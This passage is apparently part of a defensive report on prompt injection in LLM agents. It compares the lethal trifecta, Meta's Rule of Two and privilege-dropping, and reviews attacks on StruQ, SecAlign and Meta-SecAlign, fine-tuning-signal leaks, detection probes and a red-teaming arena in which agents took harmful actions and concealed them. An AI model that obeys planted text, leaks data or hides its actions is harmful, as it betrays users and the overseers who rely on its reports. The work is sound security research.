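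A single tool can supply the whole trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. When researchers report such flaws, the product's maker usually blocks the route by which data could leave. No maker can do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, and Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.

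The route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that Willison welcomed in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests with fixed rules. Even then, planted text can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief said that the setting removes some functionality and is meant for people at unusually high risk.

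Restricting a route by which data can leave is harder than closing it. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker could not get Claude to add private data to an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. As Willison reported in July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

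Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. A planted email that gets the support assistant to pay out a refund does harm even if no private data leaves the shop.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes harmful changes. Until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

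- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a customer record or an account balance. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties within one session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

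In Meta's example, an attacker could use a spam message to instruct an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. Without A, the assistant reads only email from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or has to wait for a person to check each draft. Removing A protects the user less than it seems to, because a friend may forward a stranger's text.

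An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. It could browse the web with no access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it gains access to internal systems. The web text stays in the context, so the switch must be one-way, and the agent should not be able to change those internal systems afterwards.

The rule takes its name from one adopted in 2019 by the developers of Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome. Chromium code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, cited in Willison, 2025). Programmers can often comply by choosing a safer language, but LLM applications have no equivalent option yet. If the model counts as the unsafe language, Chromium's rule permits either untrusted input or high privilege but not both, which is stricter than Meta's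 version.

Willison made a related objection to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. By this definition, a refund tool has both B and C, and an agent that uses it and also reads customers' emails has all three properties. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's clarification answers the objection, but the rule now depends heavily on correctly deciding which systems are sensitive.

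Meta says that the rule does not prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in an agent's answer, and that supervision fails if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is meant to supplement least privilege, the older principle of giving each program only the access its task requires.

### Dropping privileges to those of the author

David C recommends that a model have no more privileges while it is reading someone's text than that person has, a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't read other customers' orders or issue refunds, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule covers both theft and harmful changes, and nobody has to work out which combinations of access are dangerous.

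It is hard to know whose text the model is reading, because a sender's address can be false and an attachment may be someone else's work. If the context contains text from several people, the safe course is to keep only the privileges they all share, so one web page by an unknown author can remove almost all of them. Applied strictly, the rule would even stop the assistant from replying, because no customer may send email in the shop's name. A practical test is whether the shop would let the text's author take the same action on its website. Logged-in customers can usually see their own orders and request a refund there, but they can't approve one.

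*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) applies the idea to each part of an action. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file a report in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the contents of the tables, but only the user may name the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, ordinary code blocks the call, and the agent can still complete the user's task.

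Their prototype accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers made it trust all sources equally, it accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. They have not yet tested it against adaptive attacks or measured attack success in a complete running agent.

Permissions can also depend on the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose permissions are fixed before it reads any of the project's files, and each sub-agent gets narrower permissions. In the paper's tests, planted instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the other arrangements, and the agent still completed 68 of 75 repairs. The method can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the task needs.

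The three rules give different answers for the support assistant:

| Planted text makes the assistant… | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| email other customers' orders to the attacker | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| issue a refund, with no private data leaving | Not covered | Covered if the payment system counts as sensitive | Covered |
| tell a customer the wrong returns policy | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if replying in the shop's name counts as a privilege |

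### Counting the support assistant's leak paths

A leak path runs from an untrusted input through a private store to an outward channel. Because all the text shares one context, any input can lead to any store and any channel, so the number of paths is the number of inputs times the number of stores times the number of channels.

Suppose the shop's internal staff page now shows replies as plain text, so employees' browsers no longer load outside images. The assistant still has three untrusted inputs (customer emails, attachments and linked web pages), two private stores (order records and staff notes) and two outward channels (sending email and fetching links). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leak paths.

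Web fetching is the obvious thing to remove first because it appears twice, as an input and as an outward channel. Without it, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths remain:

1. email → order records → reply
2. email → staff notes → reply
3. attachment → order records → reply
4. attachment → staff notes → reply

Cutting the number of paths from twelve to four does not cut the risk by two thirds, because an attacker needs only one and may never have planned to use the others. The count is useful as a checklist, and the aim is to reduce one of its three factors to zero.

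Letting the assistant reply only to the sender closes none of the four paths, because the sender may be the attacker. An attacker could send a message containing an instruction to look up another customer's orders, and receive them in the reply.

The shop would do better to restrict the private stores, by limiting lookups to the sender's own orders and withholding the staff notes. Ordinary code, rather than the model, must then choose the customer account, because planted text could otherwise get the model to choose someone else's. With these limits, the four paths no longer lead to other people's data. Order records and staff notes may also contain text written by other customers, a complication left out of the count, and the same limits deal with it.

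The sender's own data still needs protection. An honest customer may forward an attachment that an attacker wrote, and here the reply restriction does help, because the answer goes back to the customer. Always sending the reply to the address already on the account also protects against someone who forges a customer's address. The reply should be plain text, because opening a formatted email can load images from outside sites and leak data. Willison described in May 2026 how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files this way through emails sent to the user's own inbox.

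Removing and narrowing tools are two of the shop's options. It can also split the work between agents or require an employee's approval. Each has a cost for customers or staff:

| Capability | Remove it | Narrow it | Split the work | Require approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetching | Customers must describe what a page shows | Only the delivery company's tracking service works | Details that don't fit a fixed form get lost | Customers wait while staff check each link |
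| Order lookup | The assistant can answer only general questions | Questions about a gift someone else ordered go to staff | Unusual questions may need a second exchange | Even "Where is my parcel?" has to wait |
| Staff notes | Customers repeat what they told an employee earlier | Staff must mark which notes the assistant may use | The answering agent sees only a few fixed facts | Staff read the notes themselves before releasing them |
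| Refunds | Staff handle every refund | Unusual cases go to staff | The deciding agent can't consider the customer's full account | Customers wait, and staff spend time checking |

For web fetching, narrowing the access is probably the best trade-off. Code could take the tracking number from the order, request the parcel's status from the delivery company's service, and give the model one of a few fixed answers, such as "delivered" or "delayed". The model would never choose a web address or read a page. A list of permitted sites is weaker protection. Willison recounts that Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers took it over and received customer data there.

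A later change to the assistant can bring the paths back, so the shop should repeat the count whenever someone adds a tool. Wang and colleagues' checker can do part of this automatically. It examines the whole set of skills in under a millisecond each time one is installed, but it detects only their ten forbidden combinations. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that enforces such limits while an agent runs and that blocked both forbidden combinations in its test.

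### Refunds

None of these changes makes the refund tool safe. An email or attachment can still lead the assistant to issue a refund, even if no private data leaves the shop.

The shop can limit the damage with fixed rules in code: a refund goes only to the original payment method, never exceeds the price paid and happens only once per order. An attacker then can't send money to an account of their choice, but could still try to get a refund on their own order and keep the goods. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) has a case study on a customer-service chatbot, where one of the proposed designs limits the model to selecting from a fixed set of actions.

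Splitting the work between two agents adds another check. One agent reads the email and fills in a form with the order number and a reason from a fixed list. A second agent makes the decision using the form and the order record, but never sees the email. In the agent team built in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a payment also needs two agents, and the operating system's kernel (the core that controls access) limits which agents and tools each agent can reach. The split loses much of its value if the form has a free-text box, because a planted instruction can pass through it to the second agent.

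Even a strict form lets through false claims, such as that an intact parcel arrived broken. The shop can handle these as it would without an LLM, by asking for the parcel back or having an employee review expensive claims.

### Whether useful agents need all three capabilities

The usual objection is that these rules forbid the agents people most want. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to fix each new bug report. Live problems are hard to solve without the live system's data, and those that involve outside software are also hard to solve without searching the web. A web search brings in untrusted text and sends a query out, so this agent has the whole trifecta.

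A job that needs all three capabilities may not need them at the same time. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests splitting the work into stages. To fix a bug, for example, an agent with access to the code first lists what it needs to find out. A new session, with web access but no access to private data, does the research and writes up the results. The agent with the code then uses those results to fix the bug. A person reads the file passed on at each stage. This takes time, but it is essential because the research results may contain planted text.

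Another option is to accept a less capable agent. *Agentic Email* describes an email assistant with read-only access and no internet connection, which saves draft replies in a plain text file for a person to review. It calls this "far less capable than full agentic email" but says the loss may be necessary to reduce risk. Meta allows all three capabilities under supervision. It acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit its rule well, such as background work where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other agents could supervise instead.

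Anthropic's results are the best evidence for keeping all three capabilities and relying on better defences. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, the software decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

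Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a project whose plausible set-up instructions install a malicious package. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, about 4% of scenarios could still be vulnerable despite no attack succeeding in the test, and real attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

If an agent needs all three, limiting the possible loss makes the remaining risk easier to accept. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The shop could similarly set a daily limit on automatic refunds. But it can't recover other customers' addresses once they leak, so it has much less reason to risk an unrestricted order lookup.

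## What access to model weights lets attackers and defenders do

After limiting what its support assistant can reach, the shop still has to choose between running an open-weight model on its own machines and paying to use a closed one. This choice doesn't determine whether an indirect attack is possible, because the attacker only has to place text where the assistant will read it, and anyone can email the shop. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same exposure in Google's closed model. An outsider can download the weights of an open-weight model but has no way to inject a prompt if the model reads only what trusted staff have written.

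Model weights matter while the attacker is preparing the injected text. Someone with a copy of the model can test thousands of versions cheaply and privately before sending one.

### Three levels of access

| Access | What the attacker learns | What a trial costs | Who can notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's answer, or sometimes nothing | One request to the model, or one message to the target | The provider can limit or ban accounts on its service; the application's operator can block senders |
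| Scores or fine-tuning through the provider | Numbers showing how close an attempt came | The provider's fees, and sometimes hours of waiting | The provider can withhold the numbers, restrict settings or ban accounts, if it recognises the activity |
| Full weights | Everything the model computes, including how a change to the text would affect the answer | Computing time on the attacker's own hardware | Nobody, until the attacker sends the finished text |

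Text-only access gives some attackers more feedback than others. A customer who emails the support assistant gets a reply and can use it to revise the next email, while the job candidate gets no feedback. Attempts on the live assistant also remain in the shop's inbox, where staff may notice that one person has written two hundred times. An attacker can avoid this by practising on the same hosted model through a private account, where only the provider could notice the attempts.

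Attackers can succeed without the weights, using only text, if they can make many attempts. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a method of retraining open-weight models to resist injection, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, office software, Slack and travel booking. An attacker without the weights who was allowed 800 attempts per task succeeded in 78.8% of cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against Meta-SecAlign and other defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. That test used 40 cases selected because the model was vulnerable to them, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an average attack works.

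Scores make the search more efficient because they distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Some hosted services return the probability of each token with the answer. According to *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), providers have recently begun to withhold these probabilities or return only a few of them, which leaves too little information to guide a search well.

### What a fine-tuning service gave away

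The same researchers found another source of scores. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, and report during training how far its answers are from the desired ones. Customers need this figure to see whether the training is working. Labunets and colleagues showed that the figures from Google's Gemini service could also guide an attacker without access to the weights.

They used 40 indirect injections from a public benchmark and asked another model, GPT-4o, to judge the results. As a control, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the service's figures. Success rates are shares of the 40 cases, averaged over repeated runs:

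| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's original text | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with the service's figures | 65.3% | 82.0% |

A little under half of the improvement came from trying many variants and keeping the best, which doesn't require the leaked signal. The leaked signal accounted for the rest, about 21 percentage points for each model. The attack succeeded only roughly 10% to 20% of the time when the planted text tried to send users to a fake password page.

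All the attacks together cost less than $10 because fine-tuning was free at the time, but each case took about 15 hours on the older model and 60 on the newer one. The jobs looked like ordinary fine-tuning, so Google had no obvious way to recognise attackers, and the right to ban them helped it little.

The researchers told Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the service's settings so that users could no longer match the reported figures to individual inputs. Both models are now obsolete, and the result doesn't show how well today's Gemini resists injection. It shows that keeping the weights secret may not be enough if another part of the service reveals what the model computes. The researchers also compared other providers' settings and found that some did not rule out the same attack. Tighter settings also give honest developers less control over their training.

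### White-box attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

The best-studied white-box attacks target StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the model. Both use reserved tokens to mark where instructions end and data begins, and a filter strips those tokens from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ then trains the model to ignore instructions planted in the data. SecAlign trains it to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instructions.

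With the weights, an attacker can run a gradient-guided search, which uses the model's own calculations to estimate which changes to a text would make the answer they want more likely. *StruQ* (2024) reported that retraining a Llama model reduced this attack's success rate from 97% to 58%. *SecAlign* (2024) reported success rates less than a quarter of StruQ's.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, objected that the original tests relied mostly on a single planted command. They tested the published StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3 8B against a wide range of planted tasks, with 50 cases drawn from seven language tasks and 25 from a multiple-choice exam. Because some tasks allow partial credit, they scored how well the model did the attacker's task on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard gradient-guided search scored 0.80 and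 0.88 against StruQ on the two sets, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. A version adapted to the defences scored higher still. The experiments ran on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which a hobbyist could afford.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, kept the original test, in which the attacker wins if the answer begins with one chosen word. They designed a search that exploits how the model distributes its attention over the text, and ran it on 40 cases per model. The results of the strongest attacks in both studies were:

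| Defended model | Jia and colleagues: average score on the attacker's task (language tasks / exam) | Pandya and colleagues: share of 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3 8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 77.5% |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | not tested | 95% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3 8B | 0.46 / 0.88 | 20% to 72.5% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | not tested | 75% to 82.5% |

The ranges for SecAlign depend on how much text the attacker could add. On Llama-3, the attack success rate rose from 20% with 20 extra tokens to 57.5% with 25 and 72.5% with 35. An email or web page has room for far more than 35 tokens, so a test that allows only a few can make a defence look better than it is.

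Part of the gap between these results and the original ones may be due to a mistake in the original code, which apparently prepared its attacks for one prompt format and tested them in another. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated the standard search on 50 cases and found higher attack success rates than the original papers had reported. Against StruQ, the rate was 42% instead of 4% on Llama-3 and 88% instead of 15% on Mistral. Against SecAlign, it was 6% instead of 0% on Llama-3 and 18% instead of 1% on Mistral.

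SecAlign still made attacks harder, and both defences did well against simple ones. In tests by Jia and colleagues, a fixed, hand-written attack scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against the defended models, and between 0.46 and 0.52 against the original. Someone who copies an attack from the internet would therefore usually fail. The white-box attackers also knew the whole prompt, which Pandya and colleagues say is often unrealistic. Someone writing to the shop wouldn't know the staff notes or the exact wording of the assistant's instructions. The models tested were also small, answered single questions and had no tools to misuse.

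Designing white-box attacks once required a specialist, but AI can now do some of the work. *Claudini* (2026) reports that search methods devised by AI agents succeeded 100% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best conventional method. The agents had developed these methods on other models for a different purpose. Anyone who publishes a hardened model should expect attackers to have good tools for finding attacks that work against it.

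### Retraining for better resistance

Defenders can use the weights too, and published retraining methods have improved since SecAlign. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that the original SecAlign made larger models much worse at agent work. Because SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, that may be the user's own request, so the model sometimes returned nothing.

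Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning largely fixed this. With Llama-3.3 70B, the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, above the original model's 59.8%. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model. But as the 78.8% figure shows, the method was still vulnerable to an attacker who could make hundreds of attempts.

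*SecPO* offers an explanation and a remedy. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train the model by minimising this quantity for each example:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y₊*|*x*) / π₀(*y₊*|*x*) ) − log( π(*y₋*|*x*) / π₀(*y₋*|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is an input with a planted instruction, *y₊* is the answer to the user's task and *y₋* is the answer to the planted instruction. π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model in training may move from the original. L falls as the model in training makes *y₊* more likely relative to *y₋* than the original did.

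The original model, which serves as the reference, is easy to mislead on *x*, so Chen and colleagues calculate the π₀ terms from the same input without the planted instruction, where the original model behaves well. This gives more weight to the examples in which the planted instruction misled the original model most. They also replace simple training attacks with the strongest ones an automated search can find in up to 240 tries.

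Against a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained this way, 8.8% of attacks succeeded after 800 attempts per task. The researchers saw no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. They published the hardened model and their training examples, so other operators can retrain a model without generating attacks themselves.

The 8.8% figure assumes that the attacker lacks the weights, although anyone can download them. Chen and colleagues argue that gradient-guided search tends to produce unreadable text, which a filter can catch, and they also report some improvement against two white-box attacks. An operator can also train the model further and keep the new weights private. Attackers would then have to develop their attacks on the public version, and those attacks might not work on the private one.

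### Detectors that read internal activity

Open weights also let an operator watch the model's internal activity as it reads. One method, from *Attention Tracker* (2024), uses attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each of which distributes its attention differently. For each head in a selected group, the detector calculates

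focus = A(*I*) / ( A(*I*) + A(*D*) )

where A(*I*) is the attention on the user's instruction and A(*D*) is the attention on the data. It averages the result over the group and raises an alarm if the average is too low, on the theory that planted instructions draw attention away from the real one. The paper found that the same heads responded across several datasets, which suggested that the method would work on new data without further training.

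The usual measure of such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Attention Tracker scored 1.00 on both benchmarks used by Jia and colleagues, yet it missed 69% of attacks on the exam questions because its alarm threshold was badly set. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the detector, it missed 66% to 96% of them on the language tasks and all of them on the exam. They could adapt the attacks because the detector works entirely from the model's weights, which they also had.

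The method also fails in agents without any adaptation. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, measured an average AUROC of 0.97 on single prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. Tool results are long and structured, and in one model about 42% of attention heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack. Giving each head its own weight raised the score to 0.94 when the detector was trained on AgentDojo, but only to 0.62–0.65 when it was trained on other data. Their AgentDojo set had 51 samples, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the drop is large.

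A different approach is to train a probe, a classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used to identify roles. Published probes for agents, such as the one in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), had near-perfect scores. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, suspected that the tests were too easy. They built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as how far the conversation had gone and the length of the latest tool result, and no data from the model itself. It scored 0.91 to 0.98. In the standard test data, planted text arrives at predictable points and makes tool results longer, so a probe can score well by recognising when planted text usually arrives.

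The researchers then tested the probes on harder cases, using the same point in the same task without the injection, and harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Across six open models, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of the cases without the injection and 98% of the harmless notices. A new probe, trained with similar harmless cases, flagged 17% and 11%, respectively. With its threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this improvement in detection came from a better classifier, while the new training data mainly reduced false alarms.

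False alarms matter because a probe usually selects which tool results go to a slower and more expensive check. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million results to that check, and the new one would send 74,000. If each check takes one second, that is about 88 hours of checking with the standard probe and 21 with the new one.

In applications the new probe had not trained on, it still raised few false alarms but caught only 82% of the successful attacks. A simple text filter, which needs no weights, caught 38% on the same applications with a threshold carried over from the old ones. When the researchers set the thresholds on the new application's own traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%. An operator who can collect such traffic may therefore gain little from reading the model's activations, at least on this benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath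 did not test attacks adapted to the probe. A probe trained in private should be harder to evade than Attention Tracker, since the attacker can't reproduce it exactly, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Detection alone can also stop a legitimate task, because the application has to discard the whole suspicious document. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) use attention to locate the planted words and remove only those, so the model can continue with the rest. This, too, requires access to the model's internals.

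Customers of a closed model can't build such detectors, but they may benefit from the provider's. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Customers depend on the provider to set the detection threshold and to supply evidence that the detector works.

### What an operator gains and takes on

An operator who runs the model also controls its version. A provider may change or retire a hosted model, and the shop's old test results may then no longer apply. A downloaded model stays the same until the operator replaces it, so any detector trained on its activations stays usable. But its weaknesses also remain until the operator learns of a fix and applies it.

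The shop can also keep customer emails and order records on its own machines, so they can't leak from the provider. Planted instructions could still make the assistant email those records to an attacker.

The protection in *Meta-SecAlign* depends on the application placing outside text in a separate "input" role and on the surrounding software preventing that text from imitating another role. If a developer pastes a customer's email into the user's message instead, nothing marks the email as data. Whoever runs the model must check both conditions each time the prompt format or the serving software changes, a new task that is easy to overlook.

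The operator must also supply the safeguards that a provider might have included. Google says it protects Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app with several layers, including training against attacks and red-teaming (attacks by its own testers). Anthropic added safeguards to its browser extension and tests it with an automated attacker that gets 100 attempts per environment. Some of these safeguards may belong only to the finished products, so a developer who pays for access to either company's model should ask which ones are included.

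*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and concluded that operators need to add several layers of security controls. The paper is weak evidence about prompt injection because its tests mix injection with jailbreaks and it also promotes professional AI security products. Its recommendation is still sound, since a downloaded model comes with no filter on incoming documents and nobody watching for abuse. For the support assistant, someone at the shop would have to keep logs, limit how many messages one sender can submit and investigate repeated near-identical emails. If the shop rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the company takes on some of these duties, and the contract should list them.

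Downloading weights adds a risk because someone may have altered them. Shao and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Jia and colleagues cite, describe making models vulnerable to prompt injection by poisoning their alignment training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. Ordinary tests of ability might not reveal such a change. An operator should download from the publisher's own account, compare the file's checksum with the published one, and choose a file format that can't run code when it loads. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but it doesn't show whether the model's training was poisoned. Modified copies from third parties, such as compressed or further-trained versions, can't match the original checksum, so the operator has to trust whoever made them or make the changes in-house.

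### Questions to ask before choosing

| Question | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders put text in front of the model? | "Yes, but the weights are secret." |
| How many attempts could one attacker make before anybody noticed? | Nobody counts them |
| Did the people who tested the model's resistance have its weights? | They didn't, and the weights are public |
| Did they revise their attacks after failures? | They replayed a fixed list |
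| Does the hosted service return token probabilities or training figures? | It does, and the provider has not considered how attackers might use them |
| Which of the provider's safeguards apply to the service on offer? | The documentation describes only the provider's own apps |
| Will the provider announce changes to the model and keep the old version available for a while? | The model can change without notice |
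| Where do prompts and logs go, and who can read them? | Nobody has checked the logging settings |
| Who will install new model versions and security fixes? | The person who set up the system, if they have time |
| Who will watch for repeated attacks and block the sender? | The shop and the hosting company each expect the other to do it |
| Has the detector seen normal traffic from this application? | Its makers report only an AUROC from a public benchmark |
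| Where did the weights come from? | A third party's copy with no checksum or record of changes |

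## Comparing open-weight and closed models on resistance to injection

The shop still needs to know how often each candidate model would follow planted text. In several tests that used the same attacks on both kinds of model, open-weight models mostly did worse than closed ones. But closed models differ so much from one another that the shop can't judge a model just by knowing it is closed.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

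The security company Gray Swan ran the largest of these tests, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. As Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attempt went like this:

1. The participant chose a scenario and a model, whose name the website hid behind a random alias.
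2. The website showed a conversation in which a user had given an agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email.
3. The participant wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was reading, such as the body of a marketing email.
4. The agent continued for a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls.
5. If the participant submitted the result, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it.

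Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published rates exclude four of these, which were a pilot. In the email scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a closed model, was the easiest at 8.5%. Participants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

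Four of the models had open weights: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL 235B and the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, which was above the 3.2% rate across the whole competition but below the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario it faced. Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models as generally less robust, and the Claude and GPT models as the most resistant. Despite its retraining, Meta-SecAlign was less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

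These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because an attack counts only if the model also conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those. For an agent that works unattended, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because nobody may read the agent's final answer.

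Other conditions make the results hard to apply to a real product. The attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to cause, while someone emailing the shop would have to guess both. Gray Swan also asked providers to switch off their filters, and ten of the 13 models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many applications use.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. This calls for some caution about a ranking that Anthropic's models lead, although the hidden names made it difficult for participants to favour anyone. Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity. But most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks were not clearly more successful against models that faced more attackers.

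More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also notes that robustness did not consistently increase with capability. In a separate evaluation, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, including for attacks that made them run malware or send out users' login credentials.

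### Whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker who can't practise on the shop's model may practise on a different one. To measure how well this works, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. They also added Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning to the models tested.

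| Model attacked | Weights | Share of the collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model. The collection also favours the robust models, since most of its attacks were collected from successes against weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 for only 44.

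How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model, so an attack that broke Opus 4.5 was about as dangerous to other models as to Opus 4.5.

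Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. Selection may explain some of the effect, because only an unusually good attack gets past Opus 4.5. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's summary for a general audience, says that someone who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells testing and monitoring for agents, but the data support it fairly well for the models in the competition.

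Choosing an unusual model would therefore give the shop little protection. An attacker could develop a message against the strongest hosted model, paying for each attempt, and the message would have a good chance of working on whatever model the shop runs. But attacks that people wrote for Qwen3 VL were of little use against Claude, so attackers who practise free and in private on an open-weight model mainly threaten operators of that model and of others about as weak. The experiment did not include white-box attacks, which might transfer differently.

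### Results on current models

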